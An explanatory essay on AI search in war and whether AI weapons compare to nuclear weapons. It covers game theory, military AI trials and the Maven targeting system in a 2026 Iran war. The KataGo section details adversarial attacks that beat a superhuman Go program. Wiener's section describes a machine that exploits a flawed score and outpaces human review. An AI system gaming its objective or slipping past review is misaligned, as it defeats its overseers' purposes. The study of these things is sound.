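# AI search in war, and whether AI weapons are comparable to nuclear weapons

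## Machine search, rival states and nuclear weapons

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating many candidate answers, scoring each one against an objective, and keeping the best. Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), or are trying to use it, to search for targets, hidden enemy forces, flaws in enemy software, battle plans and new weapon designs, and their rivals are doing the same. Some writers conclude that the weapons this contest produces are dangerous on the scale of nuclear weapons and need the same kind of control. Judging that conclusion requires an understanding of what machine search does, what nuclear weapons do, and the reasoning that connects the two.

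### How search works

A courier with five parcels for different addresses can deliver them in 120 possible orders, called candidates. The courier scores each candidate by a measure called the objective, such as total driving time, and picks the one with the lowest score. With ten parcels there are 3,628,800 orders, and with twenty there are more than two quintillion, too many for even a computer to try. A program instead generates promising routes, drops the poor ones and varies the good ones. An AI system that has learned from past deliveries can propose better routes and estimate more accurately how long each will take.

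Search is as old as the field of AI. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon treated problem solving as generating possible solutions and testing them. The solution a search selects is best only by the chosen measure. If a courier scores routes by driving time alone, the winning route may reach a customer who has already left for work.

Now suppose a thief studies the van's movements. If the courier drives the fastest route every day, it becomes the easiest one to rob, so the courier's best choice depends on what the thief expects. This is competitive search, which is common in war. Each side's best answer depends on what the other side finds or does.

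### What states search for

When a military searches for targets, the candidates are people, vehicles or buildings, and each candidate's score estimates how likely it is to be a threat. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender system as combining phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranking people by that score for possible attack.

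Searching for hidden forces, such as missile launchers or submarines, means judging how well each possible position fits the satellite images, sounds and magnetic readings. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, reports a long-standing effort to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a submarine's hull from background noise, and to combine several kinds of signal.

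Search works well for finding software flaws because a program either misbehaves on a given input or does not. The high-risk capabilities listed in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) include AI agents that find vulnerabilities in large bodies of code and write working attacks on them. The most prized attacks are "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

Military planning aids do much the same with decisions. Wood and colleagues write that these aids can "generate, evaluate, and rank alternative courses of action" for a commander. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain a trap, an attractive move that turns bad only several decisions later. A side whose machines search further ahead can set traps that the other side cannot avoid.

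AI can also search for designs for molecules, materials, sensors and whole weapons. *The LLM Mirage* argues that the right test of a dangerous model is whether it can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, since a model may answer questions about nerve agents correctly and still be unable to do either. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI's greatest contribution to insecurity may come through this sort of research, which could find cheaper and more lethal ways to cause catastrophic damage. Pruet and colleagues, who avoid forecasts, use undersea sensing to illustrate the speed that worries them. If AI made the field advance ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 it would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment.

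### Three meanings of "AI weapon"

An AI weapon is a weapon whose effect depends on AI, and the dependence can take three forms.

AI may select the target, as Lavender does by supplying a ranked list. People then decide whether to strike, and the bomb they use may be an ordinary one.

AI may carry out the attack. The usual case is the autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes a US Defense Department directive that defines it as a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Warfare* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term used in international law. No definition is universally accepted, and autonomy comes in degrees. For instance, the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that guides a drone onto its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot, which makes a remote-controlled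 weapon autonomous for the last stretch of its flight. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network unaided also counts as AI carrying out an attack.

AI may instead have designed the weapon. A chemical agent that a model discovered could go into a shell from the 1950s that needs no computer.

Wood and colleagues think arguments about "AI" in general go wrong because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with many applications. The differences between systems matter in a comparison with nuclear weapons. How many people an AI target list can kill in one attack depends on the munitions available, while the number an AI-designed pathogen can kill depends on biology and on whether anyone can make and spread it.

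### What a nuclear weapon does

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly one kilogram underwent fission, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American body that has followed the survivors' health for decades. That kilogram released as much energy as 16,000 tons of TNT, or 16 kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb, which used plutonium, released 21 kilotons. About half of the energy went into blast, 35 percent into heat and 15 percent into radiation, according to the foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014).

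Heat arrives before the blast because it travels at close to the speed of light. *The Effects of Nuclear War* compares it to a two-second flash from an enormous sunlamp. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it fatally burned people without shelter within about 1.2 kilometres of the point below the explosion, and in Hiroshima it burned exposed skin up to 3.5 kilometres away. The blast covered the first kilometre in two seconds. It caused catastrophic damage to wooden houses within two kilometres and brought down many reinforced concrete buildings within 500 metres. People died under the wreckage or from flying debris and glass.

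Radiation killed more slowly. It destroys cells that divide quickly, including the bone marrow cells that make blood, and its victims died of bleeding and infection, most of them about a month after the bombing. The dose halved with every 200 metres of distance. Radiation also caused cancers for decades. The foundation estimates that there were perhaps 1,900 by 2000, far fewer than the number of deaths in the first months.

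Those deaths numbered between 90,000 and 166,000 in Hiroshima, a city of about 345,000 people, and between 60,000 and 80,000 in Nagasaki, which had about 260,000. The ranges are wide because the bombing destroyed military personnel records, whole families died and left nobody to report their deaths, and each city held an unknown number of forced labourers.

Nuclear-scale harm means tens of thousands of deaths or more from one attack. The definition specifies one attack because conventional wars have killed far more people than the Nagasaki bomb did, but over months or years and in many separate attacks.

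### Who has nuclear weapons, and what deterrence is

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in June 2026. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert. The breakdown by country below comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), which they have since updated to 2026. Its total agrees with SIPRI's, but the two counts are not independent because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda produce both.

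| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) calculate in *World nuclear forces* that the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Many of today's weapons are much more powerful than those of 1945. Even North Korea, with the smallest arsenal, has tested a device of more than 150 kilotons, over nine times the Hiroshima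 yield.

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the standard explanation is deterrence: preventing an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it gains. The logic fits in one line. Let G be what an attacker would gain, C what retaliation would cost it, and p the chance that retaliation comes. The attack is a bad bet as long as

p × C > G.

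If an attacker values the gain at 10 and the harm from retaliation at 1,000, it should hold back unless it believes the chance of retaliation is below one percent. Leaders do not do calculations like this in a crisis, but the formula shows why nuclear states care so much about p. An attacker that could destroy every enemy warhead in a surprise strike would face no nuclear retaliation, however severe the threat was.

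The answer to that problem is a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. These weapons survive largely because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines for this. A submarine loses most of its deterrent value if an enemy can locate it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and so make a preventive strike on them less risky. This would lower p in the formula.

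### The argument

The case for ranking AI weapons with nuclear weapons joins claims that different writers make separately. What follows is a reconstruction, in nobody's exact words:

1. AI search gives a military advantage to the state that uses it.
2. Rivalry therefore drives states to use it.
3. Its use can lead to nuclear-scale harm.
4. Another use of force on that scale would end society.

So AI weapons belong beside nuclear weapons as a class of catastrophic danger.

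*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when one country develops new AI military capabilities, others feel they must quickly match them. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command systems, in pursuit of what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". Kristensen and Korda add that AI's main role in nuclear command is thought, for now, to be support work such as maintenance and training. Lit Hub's *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals* reports the view that AI weapons are the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

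*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, makes the comparison most directly. It takes nuclear arms control as its model partly because nuclear arms control deals with "existential-level risks comparable to those posed by advances in military AI systems". The paper assumes the similarity more than it argues for it, and grants that no historical analogy captures AI fully. In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives and researchers signed a better-known statement, reprinted in Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement supports the comparison less than it seems to, because it concerned AI in general and did not mention weapons.

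Each premise could be false. Machine search might give no military advantage if an opponent could easily disrupt it, for example with decoys, or if armed forces could not act on what their machines found. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, doubts that armed forces could absorb the results.

The rivalry premise would fail if states could decline to use AI search without much disadvantage, or if they could agree on limits and check that others kept them. It would also fail, less obviously, if states were adopting AI for other reasons, such as saving money or pleasing suppliers. Rivalry would then not explain the adoption, and remedies aimed at the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another and prompt it to respond, would address the wrong cause.

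Premise 3 is true if either of two routes to mass death is possible. On the direct route, an AI weapon itself kills tens of thousands of people in one attack. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* identifies biological weapons as the greatest concern on this route. On the indirect route, AI search leads to a nuclear war, perhaps by exposing one side's second-strike force.

The fourth premise makes the strongest claim. "End of society" means the lasting loss of the institutions, food supply and trade that keep large populations alive, which is much worse than the loss of a city but well short of human extinction. One attack on the scale of Hiroshima could cause this only by setting off something larger, most plausibly a general nuclear war, in which nuclear states fire large parts of their arsenals at each other. So the premise is true only if one use would lead to many and society would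 not recover from them.

People's existing views of AI affect how they judge this argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the policy debate into three camps, which see AI as an overhyped "mirage", as a powerful but "normal" technology, or as a path to autonomous systems that may escape human control. Someone in the first camp will probably not accept premise 1. Specialists have not settled the matter either. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), a study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues counted "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among their most important findings.

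The comparison could hold even if premise 4 is false, because a weapon able to kill 100,000 people in an afternoon would deserve comparison with a nuclear bomb even if society survived its use. The conclusion could also misdescribe the danger even if all four premises are true. This might happen if AI search is dangerous only indirectly, by making nuclear war more likely, since nuclear weapons would then cause the deaths. Much also depends on the meaning of "class". It may mean the legal category of weapons of mass destruction, which the United Nations defined in 1948, or only a group of dangers that call for similar precautions, which is far easier to establish.

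## How machine search works against an opponent who adapts

Whether AI search gives a military advantage depends on how well it works once the enemy responds. Researchers have studied competitive search mostly in board games, where they can run thousands of matches and count the wins. Armed forces have also begun testing it.

### Four methods of search

Minimax, the oldest method, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Suppose a player has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can leave the player with a position worth 9 or 1. After the second, the position will be worth 5 or 4. Minimax chooses the second move, which guarantees at least 4, because a competent opponent would answer the first with the reply that leaves the player with 1. In a longer game, the rules fix the values of the final positions, so the program starts there and works backwards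 through every earlier choice in the same way.

A computer can search the whole of noughts and crosses, but not the whole of Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Programs for such games use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the possibilities. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves, favouring those that have done well so far but sometimes trying neglected ones. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, it estimates who is winning. Early programs did this by finishing the game with random moves, while current ones use a neural network. The program then uses the estimate to adjust its rating of every move that led there, and starts again from the current position. After hundreds or thousands of these passes, called visits, it plays the move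 it has explored most.

The neural network learns by self-play, without needing human games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, made standard. For any position, the network produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program plays many games against itself, using tree search to choose the moves. It then adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search favored. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

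A newer method suits problems that are not board games. A language model writes candidate solutions, such as short computer programs, and an automatic test scores them. The model then receives the best candidates with their scores and writes variations on them. After many rounds, the result can be far better than the model's first attempt. The method depends on the quality of its test. A computer can test an attack on software by running it, but it cannot test a plan for invading an island that way.

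| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Complete rules and a value for every final position | Always makes the most damaging reply |
| Tree search with sampled play | Rules, and an estimate of who is winning | Plays roughly as the program predicts |
| Self-play | A simulator fast enough for a vast number of games, and a clear result | Plays like the program itself |
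| Language model with a test | An automatic score for each candidate | Nothing, unless the test includes an opponent |

### The hidden missile

Go and chess players see the whole board. In war each side hides what it can, and this changes the mathematics.

Suppose a defender hides a missile at site A or site B, and a searcher gets one look at one site. If the missile is there, the look finds it with probability 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B, which has more trees. If the searcher always looks at A, the defender will always use B and the searcher will never find the missile. An opponent can exploit any other fixed choice in the same way, so both sides have to choose at random and work out the right odds for each site.

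Let h be the probability that the defender uses A. A look at A succeeds with probability 0.9h, and a look at B with probability 0.6(1 − h). The searcher will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

0.9h = 0.6(1 − h), which gives h = 0.4.

Either look then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The searcher's odds follow in the same way. If the searcher looks at A with probability s, it finds a missile at A with probability 0.9s and one at B with probability 0.6(1 − s). These are equal when s is also 0.4. When each side picks A 40 percent of the time, neither can do better by changing its odds alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The searcher looks more often at B, where its sensor is worse, because the missile is more often there.

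Now suppose a better sensor raises B's detection probability to 0.9. If the defender still hid the missile at B with probability 0.6, the searcher could look there every time and succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the defender adapts by using each site half the time, so the searcher's chance of success rises only to 0.45, which is half the gain it would otherwise have made. Even with perfect sensors at both sites, the searcher would find the missile only half the time.

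For any number of sites, the equilibrium probability of finding the missile is 1 divided by the sum of 1/p across the sites, where p is the chance that searching a site finds the missile if it is there. A third site as wooded as the original B would lower the probability from 0.36 to 0.225. Adding hiding places can therefore be a cheap way to counter an expensive sensor.

This result depends heavily on the searcher having only one look. If the searcher could look at both sites at once, choosing randomly between them would no longer help the defender, who would always use B. Raising the chance of finding the target at B from 0.6 to 0.9 would then raise the searcher's overall chance of success by the full 0.3. AI may therefore help a searcher more by making many looks practical than by improving each one, whether the target is a missile launcher or a submarine.

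Equilibrium play is safe, but it does not take advantage of a weak opponent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of Admiral Nelson, whose boldness made sense because he knew how inexperienced the opposing navies were. Against a perfect enemy, the same tactics would have been reckless. In the missile game, a searcher who learns that the defender uses A 70 percent of the time can look there every time and succeed with probability 0.63. If the defender notices and moves to B, the probability falls to zero. Game theorists define a strategy's exploitability as the amount it can lose compared with equilibrium play. For a searcher who always looks at A, that is 0.36, the entire probability of success at equilibrium.

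### The attacks on KataGo

Self-play should produce strategies with low exploitability, and Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of it provably reach an equilibrium. Actual programs train on a limited number of games, played only against themselves, and there were early signs that this left gaps in their play. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo was the stronger player overall, but it lost the fourth game after an unexpected move by Lee.

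Wang and colleagues searched systematically for such gaps in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, by having it play frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

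The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without tree search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers patched KataGo to prevent that mistake and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7 percent of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It also won 72 percent of games against the unpatched program at ten million visits per move.

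Yet both adversaries play Go so badly that they lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. The results resemble rock-paper-scissors, where no choice beats all the others. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the ring attack without a computer's help.

In one of several attempts at a defence, KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the retrained versions. One used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Another used a larger ring and won 56 percent at 65,536 visits against a version from May 2024.

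Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, still won 42 percent of games when the defender used 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute, won 81 percent when the defender used 512 visits. More search did help against this attacker, which won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. As a third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

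Ju and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two types, which cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that a program can learn to resist a known attack and still lose to a newly trained one. A fair test would need an adversary trained against the new network.

KataGo's record is evidence that a machine much stronger than humans on average can still be easy to beat. How far this applies to weapons depends partly on access, because the adversary practised against an exact copy of KataGo, and an enemy at war will seldom have an exact copy of the system it faces. But an enemy that trained against a similar system might find weaknesses that the real one shares. The ring attack also works on other Go programs, and *Vision transformer*, another page from the project,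 lists five, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

### From games to war

Go suits machine search unusually well. The rules are exact, both players see the whole board, a computer can play millions of games, and everyone agrees who won. War lacks each of these features to some degree.

Of these differences, hidden information is the easiest for programs to handle. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players conceal their cards and have to randomise, much as in the missile game. But poker players know which cards are in the deck, whereas a commander may not know what weapons the enemy has, or whether a radar contact is an aircraft or a decoy.

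The lack of agreed rules is a bigger problem, because a simulator contains only the moves its designers thought of. If an enemy does something else, such as launching drones from civilian lorries, the search will not have covered it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, adds that AI has succeeded in business partly because shared laws and institutions make commercial data orderly and commercial problems repeatable, conditions that war tends to destroy.

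Data on war are also sparse, and they go out of date quickly. Image-recognition systems such as the Pentagon's Maven can train on large numbers of tank photographs, but there have been few wars between major powers and none with today's weapons. The shortage is worst for nuclear war. Wiener pointed out that humanity would probably be wiped out before there was enough experience to train a machine on.

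Finally, a state at war may not get a second chance, as a program does after losing a game of Go. The computer scientist David Parnas raised this objection in the 1980s to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for an automated shield against missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts that Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the project's computing because the project's software would have to work the first time, against warheads and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. Military software normally becomes reliable as programmers fix it in use. The US Navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this, but a missile defence battle would leave no time for repairs.

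These objections are weaker for some tasks than for others. The physics of fighter aircraft is known, so a simulator can be accurate, and shooting down the opponent is a clear result. An attacker with a copy of a program can search it for flaws without a simulator. The objections are strongest for planning a whole war, because the plan depends on what governments, allies and populations will do, and no one has a tested model of that.

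### Trials in planning and air combat

The best-documented planning trials are the US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Software teams had two weeks to build tools that propose courses of action, which are plans for using the available aircraft and weapons on a given problem. The Air Force then compared the tools with human staff.

In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, warned that some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments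 with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the tools were about as accurate as the humans. The two accounts are compatible, because human plans often fail too.

In the third experiment, 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force report (Henley, 2026). Human staff took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met the same standard. The comparison somewhat favors AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more narrowly that at least one of the tools made fewer errors than the humans did.

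These results are good evidence that AI can produce workable plans quickly, but weaker evidence that it gives an advantage over an enemy. The combat was simulated, and the organisers added weather by hand. The Air Force scored plans on whether they could work, and Henley describes no opponent who studied the plans and responded. In terms of the missile game, the trials measured how well a searcher can check a site when the missile doesn't move.

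In 2023 the X-62A, an experimental American jet based on the F-16, flew under AI control in close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In April 2026 the same jet completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find a crewed T-38 training jet, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. An intercept means finding and reaching the other aircraft, which is easier than defeating a pilot who is trying to win.

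Sweden has tested AI at longer range. In mid-2025 Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that it used sensor data to manoeuvre the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. By November 2026 Saab, which makes the Gripen, had also flown its own agents, trained for millions of simulated flight hours. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, but gives no win rate. Saab expects that the technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

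The United States has moved its tests of AI pilots from one experimental jet to converted F-16s from the standard fleet. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had flown one. A test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). The next stage is meant to examine how far pilots can trust such agents in combat.

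AI agents can fly combat manoeuvres in real aircraft, and simulators are good enough to train them. The published results don't show how the agents would fare against pilots who have had months to look for a weakness like the one KataGo has with ring-shaped groups. A pilot could not practise against an agent as often as Wang and colleagues' adversary practised against KataGo, but an enemy with a captured aircraft or stolen software could do so in simulation.

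### Wiener's argument about the score

The difficulties so far concern whether a machine can win. Wiener's concern in 1960 was what would happen if it did.

Wiener's argument begins with checkers programs that improved by reviewing their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Wiener expected armed forces to use similar machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since no one could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. People might not notice in time, because the machine works faster than they do. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine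 they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

Suppose a war game awards a point for each enemy launcher destroyed and deducts one for each launcher lost. A surprise attack that destroys 80 launchers and loses 10 scores 70, even if the enemy's remaining missiles then destroy three of the attacker's cities, because the scoring counts only launchers. A settlement that prevents the war scores zero, so a machine that searches for the highest score will choose the attack over the settlement.

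Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that any intentions it seems to have come directly or indirectly from its programmer. In comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings.

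Samuel is right that the fault lies with people, but this does little to answer Wiener, whose argument does not require a machine with a will. In the example above, the programmer's instructions cause the disaster because the machine follows them. In a 1949 draft article for *The New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener had made the point that machines would do what people asked of them, which might not be what people should have asked.

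A more practical reply is to write a better scoring rule, but this fixes only the failures its designers think of. Deducting a million points for every city lost would stop the surprise attack from winning. The designers would still need to put a value on fallout, the loss of allies and the chance of a second war ten years later, and a powerful search will tend to exploit whatever they leave out. The same problem affects any war game, including those in which researchers have language models play the leaders of nuclear states. Even a perfect scoring rule would not be enough. Go has one, and KataGo still lost because its training had not prepared it for the opponent it met.

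Another reply is that people will check the machine's proposals before acting on them. General Claude expects this to remain necessary "for the foreseeable future", but the machine's speed makes checking harder. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. In practice, the officer would read only the few that scored highest, and if the score is flawed, those are the plans most likely to have scored well because of the flaw.

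Human review is still a safeguard when there is time for it. A staff planning next month's operation can reject a plan that scores well but would lose the country. Wiener's argument is strongest when the machine has to act before anyone can review its choice, as in the missile defence battle that Parnas considered, which would have lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

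## What AI search has done in war and intelligence

The first premise of the argument is that AI search gives a military advantage to the state that uses it. "Advantage" can mean speed, accuracy, tactical success or victory. A system is fast if it finds targets sooner than a human staff would, and accurate if it identifies them correctly. Tactical success means that strikes destroy their targets and the crews come home. Victory means that the enemy stops fighting or gives up what the war was about, and a state can have the other three without it. The American military has used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, so most of the evidence comes from that war.

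### How Maven works

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a small experiment to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch. They were searching it frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Google supplied the first software, but declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. The data company Palantir later became the main contractor, and its Maven Smart System handles much more than video. According to a Newsmax explainer, the system speeds up the whole "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from detecting something to destroying it.

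Computer-vision models first pick out vehicles, aircraft and other equipment in satellite and drone images, and flag changes such as a build-up at a new site. Radar and infrared sensors can supply images through cloud. The software then combines each detection with whatever else the military knows about the place, such as the locations of mobile phones, and plots it as a dot on a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, called the result "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Each dot shows the coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. One colour marks potential targets, and another marks friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other off-limits places.

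Maven searches the things on the map and ranks them by priority. Once a target is chosen, the system searches for ways to attack it, weighing the available aircraft and weapons, and offers a commander several options. Senior American officials said they had relied on Maven for both jobs in Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Users could also question the system in ordinary language through Claude, a model from Anthropic. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over the limits on Claude's use.

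People review and authorise the proposed strikes, so Maven is an AI weapon only in the sense that AI helps select the target. People also decide earlier which kinds of target count as valuable, and they keep the records the software uses, though these roles are easier to overlook. For example, an outline around a hospital protects it only if somebody has recorded that the building is a hospital.

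### The air campaign against Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes. In the first 24 hours they hit more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to O'Connor (2026) in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Sources agree that the total later reached about 13,000 but disagree about how long that took. O'Connor says one month. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said 38 days, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley's figure fits the other evidence better. Democracy Now! reported that the Trump administration was claiming 11,000 targets on the war's 32nd day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Six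 more days at about 330 a day would raise the total from 11,000 to about 13,000.

The later pace is better evidence about Maven than the first day is. Planners had presumably prepared many of the opening targets long in advance, but a staff that keeps up 300 targets a day for weeks has to find and check new ones during the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that cuts the labour per target by a factor of more than a thousand. Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead* includes the claim that 20 people with Maven can match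 2,000 staff from 2003, a factor of one hundred. The two claims also differ on how many people the work took in 2003, perhaps because they count different jobs, and Sankar's company sells the product. The saving is probably large, but nobody outside the military can say how large. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so it is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets a human staff would have found anyway.

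Cooper maintains that the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Others judged the war by its political aims and concluded that it had not met them. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, wrote that strategic air power had failed again, even with AI's help. According to Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, a memorandum officially ended the war on 15 June, but in late November O'Connor described Iran as still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Those attacks also count against Cooper's narrower claim, since they are the kind of threat the campaign was supposed to have reduced.

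By July, Cooper had a different problem. Sources told Axios that Cooper had told the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A list can run out while the enemy is still firing if the remaining targets are hidden, mobile or quick to replace. The hiding game in the previous section suggests that this happens because a searcher finds the fixed and exposed targets first, while the defender puts whatever matters most somewhere else. Alternatively, the list may have been thorough, but destroying everything on it was not enough to make Iran give in.

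Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". This resembles Norbert Wiener's warning about a machine that wins on points but loses what its owners care about. In Iran, however, people chose the measure of success, and former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its designers programmed it to do.

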